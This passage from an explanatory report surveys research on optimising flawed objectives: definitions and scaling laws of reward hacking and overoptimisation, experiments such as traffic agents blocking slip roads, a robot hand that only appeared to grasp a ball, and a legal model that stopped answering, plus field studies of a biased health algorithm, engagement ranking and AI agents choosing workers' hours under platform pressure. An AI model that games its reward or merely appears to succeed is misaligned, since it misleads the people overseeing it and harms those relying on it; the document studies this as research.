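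Whether people should mind missing the rest depends on how utility rises among very good futures. Suppose the best feasible future is a billion times the size of the common-sense utopia and otherwise just as good. The table shows the utopia's value as a share of the best feasible value under four utility functions, where $N$ is the size of a future and the utopia has $N = 1$.

| Utility | Share of the best feasible value |
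|---|---|
| $N$ | 0.0000001% |
| $\log_2(1+N)$ | 3.3% |
| $N/(N+1)$ | 50% |
| $N/(N+0.1)$ | 91% |

The logarithm rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the utopia still achieves almost none of the possible value. The last two functions level off, and under the last one the utopia is close to the best people could hope for.

The choice between these functions affects how much risk people should take. Under the first, people should give up a guaranteed utopia for a three-in-a-billion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, which many would find absurd. They should refuse even a 90% chance under the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view is not intuitively obvious. They also consider utilities with an upper limit, but conclude that most plausible moral views, with or without a limit, are hard to satisfy.

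If utility levels off, a future that falls short in size loses less utility, but this does not protect against every error. The last two functions approach 1 but never reach it, so no future is perfect. The theorem about one wrong state still applies if there are finitely many futures to choose from, so a system that gave the worst future the top rating could still bring it about.

An upper limit on the value of good lives also doesn't help if there is no limit on how much bad lives can subtract. Suppose the value of good lives follows the last function in the table, while suffering subtracts value in proportion to its amount. If one life in a million is as bad as the others are good, the common-sense utopia loses about a millionth of a point. A future a billion times larger, with the same share of bad lives, loses 1,000 points and gains at most one, so it is far worse than extinction.

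## What experiments show about optimising a flawed objective

The fragility theorems prove that some slightly wrong objectives are disastrous, but they don't show how often such an objective arises in ordinary training. To find out, researchers train a system on a proxy and track a second score that is not used in training. They treat this second score as the true reward and check whether it falls as the proxy score rises. They usually call such a fall reward hacking, but they disagree about which baseline to measure it from.

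### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy score and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, a designer can raise the proxy score in any way without lowering the true reward.

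Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, then scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. They prove that, in general, once random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions rates every policy the same.

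Nearly every real proxy fails this test, so the test doesn't help designers tell a good proxy from a bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the way people drive now. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. But when a few self-driving cars in a simulation were rewarded for average speed, they blocked the slip roads onto a motorway, which let the traffic already on it speed up but kept the cars behind them from ever reaching their destinations.

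The toy recommender that ended with a utility of 14.14 can meet one of these definitions but not the other. Its proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the system could raise its proxy score by moving from the best state, with a utility of 20, to the final one. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, if the proxy and true utility were correlated at the start, the recommender hacked its reward if the platform started with a utility of 17 but not if it started at 12. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a third baseline, the best attainable true reward. It calls a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than that, so the recommender's proxy is misspecified whatever the platform's starting utility.

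Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In the pandemic simulation, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear watered. Another environment is a chatbot trained on a learned reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

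| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy but kept near the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not attempted |

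Unrestricted training on the proxy did worse than the base policy every time. Keeping the system near the base policy prevented this, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. That system did not hack its reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but its regret was still large. The results in the fourth column also somewhat overstate how well restriction would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best type and strength of restriction, which a designer could not do.

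The restriction's effect also depends on how it measures distance from the base policy. The usual limit on chatbot training compares only the probabilities of the system's actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time is close to the base policy by this measure, but the small changes add up and take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting the change in the states the system reached, such as glucose levels, improved on the base policy in that simulation, while limiting the change in actions did not.

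### Overoptimisation curves

Optimising a flawed objective often raises true reward before lowering it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

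They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation strength by the KL divergence from the original model, which for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, and the original model's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

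$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they fade, with separate values for each method. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. This is fairly strong evidence for the curve, since a formula chosen to fit the smaller range could easily have failed so far outside it.

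The example in the table uses made-up coefficients: $\beta = 0.4$ for best-of-$n$, $\beta = 0.5$ for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha = 1$ for both.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 1.56 (about 12 samples) | 7.4 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence where the gold score is back at zero | 6.25 (about 1,400 samples) | 54.6 |

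Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at 4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same change in score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. If $\beta$ halves in the best-of-$n$ example, the peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

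Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise varies as much as the true reward does. When the proxy score rises, the true reward then rises by half as much on average, so the proxy overstates the gain but the true reward does not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

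Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy as the language model changes. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up from one round to the next, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their formula but did not test it.

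Later work found that performance also rises and then declines without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to results from these methods. It replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the human ones in the dataset. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

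### Sudden drops

The true reward sometimes declines abruptly, without the warning that a smooth curve gives developers. In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied how reward hacking depends on optimisation power, using hand-written proxies in several simulated environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings. In some cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising.

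Such a jump makes sense if a more capable system finds a new strategy. A weak traffic controller might raise average speed a little by smoothing the flow. One that learns to block a slip road has no reason to block it only a little. Skalse and colleagues also mention a simulated running robot that learned to turn cartwheels after researchers improved its optimisation, and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

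By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only these two sizes, and they did not think either model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve fitted to today's model will hold for the next one.

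### Where more selection starts to hurt

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* why a single peak is so common in best-of-$n$ sampling. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As the number of candidate answers grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one that the proxy overrates.

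They first convert proxy scores to percentiles, so that a score $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for the original model. Suppose the true quality of an answer with score $u$ is $u - u^{20}$. Quality then rises with the proxy score for the first 85% of answers, and falls to zero for the very highest scorers. The average true quality of the best of $n$ answers is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+20}$$

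| Candidate answers | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Five candidates are better than one. Twenty are no better than one, and a hundred are much worse.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-$n$ and several related methods, the average true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. People following Neth's rule of stopping when true utility starts to fall would stop at that peak. If true reward fell first and rose later, they would stop too early and miss the improvement.

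The theorem allows for proxies that never cause a decline, so its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. The theorem also assumes a fixed original model and a single setting that controls how strongly the method selects, so it doesn't rule out the sudden changes of strategy that can occur in reinforcement learning. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, so somebody has to measure the true reward of some answers first.

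### A legal model that stopped answering

The size of the loss in an experiment can depend on how the researchers score the outcome. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. During training, the smoothed proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero.

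On 320 test questions, however, the share of right answers fell from 50% to 7%. The model answered 90% of the questions in the required format before training, but only 11% afterwards. The true reward hardly moved because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. The table shows the average score on these questions, recalculated under three ways of valuing the outcomes.

| Value of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer | Before training | After training |
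|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 0.00 | −0.86 |
| 1, −5, 0 | −1.50 | −0.12 |

The training did enormous damage if a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one, but it was an improvement if wrong legal advice does five times as much harm as right advice does good and not answering does no harm. The experiment alone can't show which assumption is right, because that depends on what a client would do with the answer.

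The model may have failed to answer because its responses were cut off, rather than because it learned to avoid commitment. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and required the answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length even beyond that limit, so the responses grew until they filled the space, and many were probably cut off before the answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for not answering. A test with a higher limit could do so. Either way, the proxy's reward for length caused the failure, but a slightly different set-up might have avoided most of it.

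When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but that comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54% to 20%, which was one right answer out of five. The evidence that it kept its legal ability is therefore weak.

### Training against many possible true rewards

If designers don't know how their proxy is wrong, they could train a system to do reasonably well under every reward function that might be the true one. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider all the reward functions that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under a reference policy. For each policy, they find which of these functions gives it the lowest reward, and they train the system to make that lowest reward as high as possible.

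Let $G$ be the gain in the proxy score over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. Liu and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation supports. The second term is the most that the unexplained part of the true reward could take away. The second term grows as the system moves into behaviour that was rare under the reference policy, because $\chi^2$ weights such behaviour heavily.

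Across five environments, systems trained this way had better worst-case returns than systems trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' restriction. This is not surprising, since Liu and colleagues trained them for worst-case returns. They also had higher and more consistent average returns over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. The method still requires the designer to choose $r$, and the guarantee holds only if the real objective belongs to the set. The guarantee is also not useful for behaviour that never occurred under the reference policy, where the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

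Another option is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a system on a hand-written proxy, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and use them to learn a correction. They then train on the corrected proxy and repeat the process. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated, so the rest of the proxy stays largely unchanged. On a set of reward-hacking tests, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. For the traffic controller, a few comparisons between a blocked slip road and normal driving might be enough. But the designers would first have to observe the bad behaviour, in a simulator or somewhere else it does no harm.

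### Whether earlier scores predict the loss

It would take much less computation to reject a bad proxy before training anything on it. Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC, their measure of the distance between reward functions, could identify bad proxies this early. In their experiment, a simulated agent had to get around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions by different methods and built a fifth, called Mirage, to make EPIC give a misleading result. They calculated each function's distance from the true reward, trained agents on it, and measured those agents' true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

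| Reward function | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, mixed behaviour | Return in the original maze | Return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
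| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned functions, a small EPIC distance from the true reward predicted a good return, even in the new maze. The prediction was only rough, because the function learned from preferences was further from the true reward than the one learned from reward labels, but agents trained on it did better in the new maze. With only four functions, two clearly good and two clearly bad, the test can't show how well EPIC would separate proxies of similar quality.

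Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches that spot, so measuring the distance on random behaviour made Mirage look better than any of the learned functions. On the behaviour of an expert, who goes straight to the goal, the distance was 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned function. Measuring the distance on a mixture of expert and random behaviour exposed the problem, because an agent acting this way often got round the wall and then wandered. The researchers knew where they had put the flaw, but a designer looking for an unknown one has to guess which behaviour will reveal it.

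The outcome also depended on how the agent learned. The method that infers rewards from demonstrations trains an agent alongside the reward function, and those agents did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained from scratch on the same finished reward functions got −27.3 and −30.7. The reward functions were apparently reasonable along the paths the first agents took and poor elsewhere, so no single score for a reward function could have predicted both agents' returns.

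For language models, the obvious way to score a reward model is by how well it predicts preferences between answers it has not seen. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same prediction error perform equally well when used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. This suggests that prediction error is useful for comparing similar reward models under the same amount of optimisation. A developer can't use it to work out how much optimisation a given reward model can withstand.

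As with the railway switches, a few badly placed errors can cause a large loss. In the best-of-$n$ example, where true quality is $u - u^{20}$, the proxy has a correlation of 0.86 with true quality and ranks about 91% of random pairs of answers correctly. Yet using the proxy to pick the best of 100 answers lowers average true quality by about two-thirds. The proxy's mistakes are confined to the top-scoring answers. A random test set rarely pairs these answers with each other, but choosing the highest scorer from a large sample almost always selects one of them.

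Liu and colleagues' bound shows how quickly a good correlation between the proxy and the true reward stops protecting people as optimisation increases. The table applies the bound to best-of-$n$ sampling, with proxy scores again expressed as percentiles. A negative number means that, for some true reward with the stated correlation, picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$ would leave people that many standard deviations worse off than taking the first answer.

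| Candidate answers | Gain in proxy score | Guaranteed true gain, correlation 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.70 | −1.44 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | −8.15 | −1.43 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee disappears at 29 candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it holds past 100 candidates but is gone by 1,000. These are worst cases, which occur only if the top-scoring candidates have unusually low true reward. Even so, the guarantee depends on both the correlation and how far the optimised system will move from the answers on which the developer measured it, so reporting the correlation alone is not enough to establish the guarantee.

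### What stands in for true utility

Most of these experiments measure a loss relative to another score, not to anybody's welfare. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one of their proxies chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidates, it chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The experiment counts this as an improvement, though most people would say that the answer got worse. The curves average over many questions, but this example is a reminder that the gold model was also trained on imperfect labels.

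Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the true reward for their chatbot. They left one cell of their results table empty because they found that a system trained directly on this "true" reward could hack it too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated their preferences from a formula instead of asking people. The legal experiment used an answer key as the true reward, which is more objective but doesn't measure what happens to a client who relies on the advice.

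The traffic and diabetes simulations come closer to measuring welfare, since journey times and blood glucose matter to people directly. Their designers still had to decide how much weight to give each outcome. For example, if a pandemic simulator counts both infections and the political damage from a lockdown, weighting them differently could change which policy looks best.

Using a gold model as a stand-in for the true reward can make the loss look larger or smaller than it is. If the gold model wrongly gives low scores to an unusual style of writing, a harmless change in style will be recorded as a loss. If it shares a bias with the proxy, such as overrating confident answers, both scores can rise while people are increasingly misled. Gao and colleagues call this second possibility the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to position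 itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Its human judges rated it highly, so an experiment that used their judgements as the true reward would have recorded no loss.

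## Losses measured in systems people use

In laboratory experiments, researchers can choose what counts as the true reward. Deployed systems have no predefined true reward, so researchers must use records, surveys and comparisons to work out what people have lost because of a hospital's software or a social media feed.

### What a field measurement needs

Suppose a bank's software turns Maria down for a loan that she would have repaid. A researcher would need a record of the software's objective before calling this a loss from misalignment, since software built to predict repayment and software built to predict profit can reject the same person for different reasons. The researcher would also need a measure, independent of the software's own scores, of what the loan was worth to Maria and the bank. The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened without the software. If the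 loan officer who used to decide these cases would also have turned Maria down, she is no worse off than under the old arrangement.

Finally, the researcher has to separate a wrong objective from poor prediction, because software with exactly the right objective could still have misjudged Maria. Let $J^*$ be the best attainable average utility, $\pi$ the policy the software follows, and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ the policy that the same data and methods would have produced with the intended objective. Then

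$$J^* - J(\pi) = \big[J^* - J(\pi_{\text{right}})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{\text{right}}) - J(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from limited skill and the second is the loss from the wrong objective. If perfect lending is worth 100, the bank's software achieves 70, and retraining it on the intended objective would achieve 85, then each loss is 15, or half of the regret of 30. The two losses can't always be separated this clearly, because changing the training objective can also change how much a system learns, as the pneumonia experiments showed.

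### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems offer patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. The product is much simpler than today's AI models, but the hospital data gave the researchers an unusually full view of its objective, inputs and results.

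The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score, automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the next year's medical spending.

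At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so poor prediction doesn't explain the gap. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect forecast of spending would have underrated their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients as reasons for the lower spending.

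To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This headline figure is not the result of a corrected algorithm, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software would have to predict, and never swapped in a sicker White patient.

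A second comparison comes closer to the second bracket of the equation. The researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data in the same way, changing only the outcome each learned to predict. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each algorithm's scores.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
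|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm that predicted total spending found patients with 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. With a different objective, the same data and methods could have found patients with 14.8%. By this measure, the wrong objective caused the programme to miss about 29% of the illness it could have reached.

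Programmes like this one don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and the table shows that predicting total spending was also a worse way to find those avoidable costs. Obermeyer and colleagues still accept that spending is a partly reasonable objective for a health system that runs the programme to save money.

Doctors had the final say on most patients but corrected little of the error. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

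The study measures who was selected for the programme but not how much their health improved, which is its main gap. It assumes, as the health systems do, that the sickest patients benefit most. If the programme prevented a tenth of its patients' flare-ups, selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of total spending would prevent a further 0.43% of all flare-ups among the patients studied. If the programme mainly helped moderately ill patients, the gain could be smaller or even negative. The researchers also found that Black patients had more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score, by an amount associated with a 30% difference in mortality. That figure describes how ill the patients were and doesn't measure deaths caused by the software.

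The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the software.

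Routine checks have been slower to develop. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) noted that researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for checking whether deployed health models would produce biased results. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric for this in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, and described earlier efforts to address bias in the underlying data as limited. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how medical societies have begun to remove race from clinical formulas. That may be a good reform, but it would not have helped here because the software never used race as an input.

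### Engagement against chronological order

Social media companies rank posts largely by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with a feed of the most recent tweets from the accounts a user follows.

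The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected that person's ten most recent tweets at the same time. Participants then saw all the tweets in a random order and rated the emotions in each one, their own reactions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

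| Outcome | Engagement ranking minus chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

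If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would seem angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Users would prefer the engagement-feed tweet about 52% of the time, or 45% if both tweets were political.

Whether the engagement ranking caused a loss depends on the baseline, as it did for the toy recommender. Users rated its tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, which is a small gain, but they rated its political tweets lower, which is a loss. Both feeds did worse than a third one that Milli and colleagues assembled afterwards from the ten of each user's 20 or so tweets that the user most wanted to see.

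This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they changed readers' feelings about either side. Giving each user what she says she wants may therefore do little for the people she dislikes, who are also affected by what she reads.

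Changing how ties were broken seemed to reduce this problem. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side than in the original feeds. This analysis was exploratory and covered only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get quite different results.

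The study has a well-documented objective, an independent measure of what users value and a clear counterfactual. It is weaker at separating the effect of the objective from the effect of prediction accuracy. Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the system was at least reasonably good at its task. But the feed of preferred tweets used people's actual answers, which a real platform would have to predict. The difference between that feed and Twitter's therefore comes partly from knowing the answers, and it overstates what changing the objective alone would achieve.

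The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Each person rated individual tweets once, so the study measures reactions to tweets rather than the effect of using Twitter for a year.

### When people's words and actions disagree

People spend more time on feeds ranked for engagement, but in their own ratings they barely prefer these feeds overall and dislike the political tweets chosen for them. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences (what people do) and stated preferences (what people say they want), and the same change can be a loss by one measure and a gain by the other.

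Economists have usually trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because the answers may not predict what people do. But neither is a perfect measure of a person's true utility. Someone might tell a researcher that she wants fewer angry tweets because that sounds respectable. She might also linger over an insult for two minutes because it upset her, and an engagement ranking would count that as interest.

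One response is to combine them, but then the weights can decide the result. Suppose political tweets from the engagement feed score 0.18 lower on stated preference, as in the study, and 0.30 higher on engagement, which is a made-up figure. With weight $w$ on the survey answers, the combined change is

$$-0.18w + 0.30(1-w)$$

This is a loss if $w$ is above 0.625 and a gain if it is below. More participants would make the two measurements more precise but would not settle which weight to use.

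The conflict may be smaller over longer periods, since some behaviour, such as coming back next month, may match what people say better than their clicks do. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. They also cite an experiment in which showing hostile posts lower in the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

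People also reveal preferences when they choose between feeds. Twitter let users switch to chronological order, so a user who stayed with the engagement feed gave some evidence that she preferred it. That evidence is weak if she didn't know about the option, or if she wanted a third kind of feed that nobody offered.

### AI agents that choose for a user

An AI agent may make decisions for the user, whereas a feed leaves the user to decide what to read. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested how five AI models choose a worker's hours when a platform's interests conflict with the worker's. The models were versions of Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-mini and Qwen.

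No workers took part, so the researchers had to define what the worker wanted. Each model chose from 27 options between 5 and 70 hours a week. If $c$ is weekly income after tax and $F(h)$ is the fatigue from working $h$ hours, the score for an option was

$$S(h) = c - F(h) - 0.5\max(0,\,400-c)$$

The last term subtracts half a point for every dollar of income below $400. For example, an option with income of $380 and fatigue of 60 would score 380 − 60 − 10 = 310. A longer week with income of $460 and fatigue of 170 would score 460 − 170 = 290. If the first option were the best available, an agent that chose the second would cause a loss of 20 points.

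The researchers varied wages and tax rates and collected 4,500 choices. For 900 of these, they told the models to pick the option with the highest score, and the models did so 899 times. For the other 3,600, they described a platform that used prompts, urgency cues or rewards to get more work completed. The models could still see every score. The table shows the results for these 3,600 choices, 720 for each model.

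| Model | Chose the best option | Chose more hours | Chose fewer hours | Average change in weekly hours | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 711 | 9 | 0 | +0.03 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 684 | 21 | 15 | −0.07 | 1.66 |
| GLM | 635 | 20 | 65 | −0.70 | 16.02 |
| GPT-mini | 513 | 196 | 11 | +1.54 | 16.16 |
| Qwen | 496 | 132 | 92 | +0.15 | 15.43 |

Qwen's average change in hours was close to zero because its increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, but it still caused one of the larger losses. GLM chose the wrong option much less often than GPT-mini but caused almost the same average loss, because each of its mistakes lost about 136 points on average, compared with about 56 for GPT-mini. GLM's worst mistake lost 1,024 points.

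For a worker who earns more than $400 a week, one point is worth one dollar of income after tax, so a loss of 16 points is like losing $16 a week. For a worker who earns less, each dollar is worth 1.5 points, so the same loss is like losing about $11. GPT-mini and Qwen added most of their extra hours at the two lowest wage levels, where they averaged 4.4 and 3.1 extra hours a week, a pattern that an average over all workers would not show.

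The design is unusually good at separating the effects of a conflicting objective from those of poor prediction, since the models could read the right answer and almost always chose it when told to. But when GLM departed from the best option, it usually chose fewer hours, which was bad for both the worker and a platform that wanted more work. Some of the loss looks more like the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues studied than like pursuit of a rival goal.

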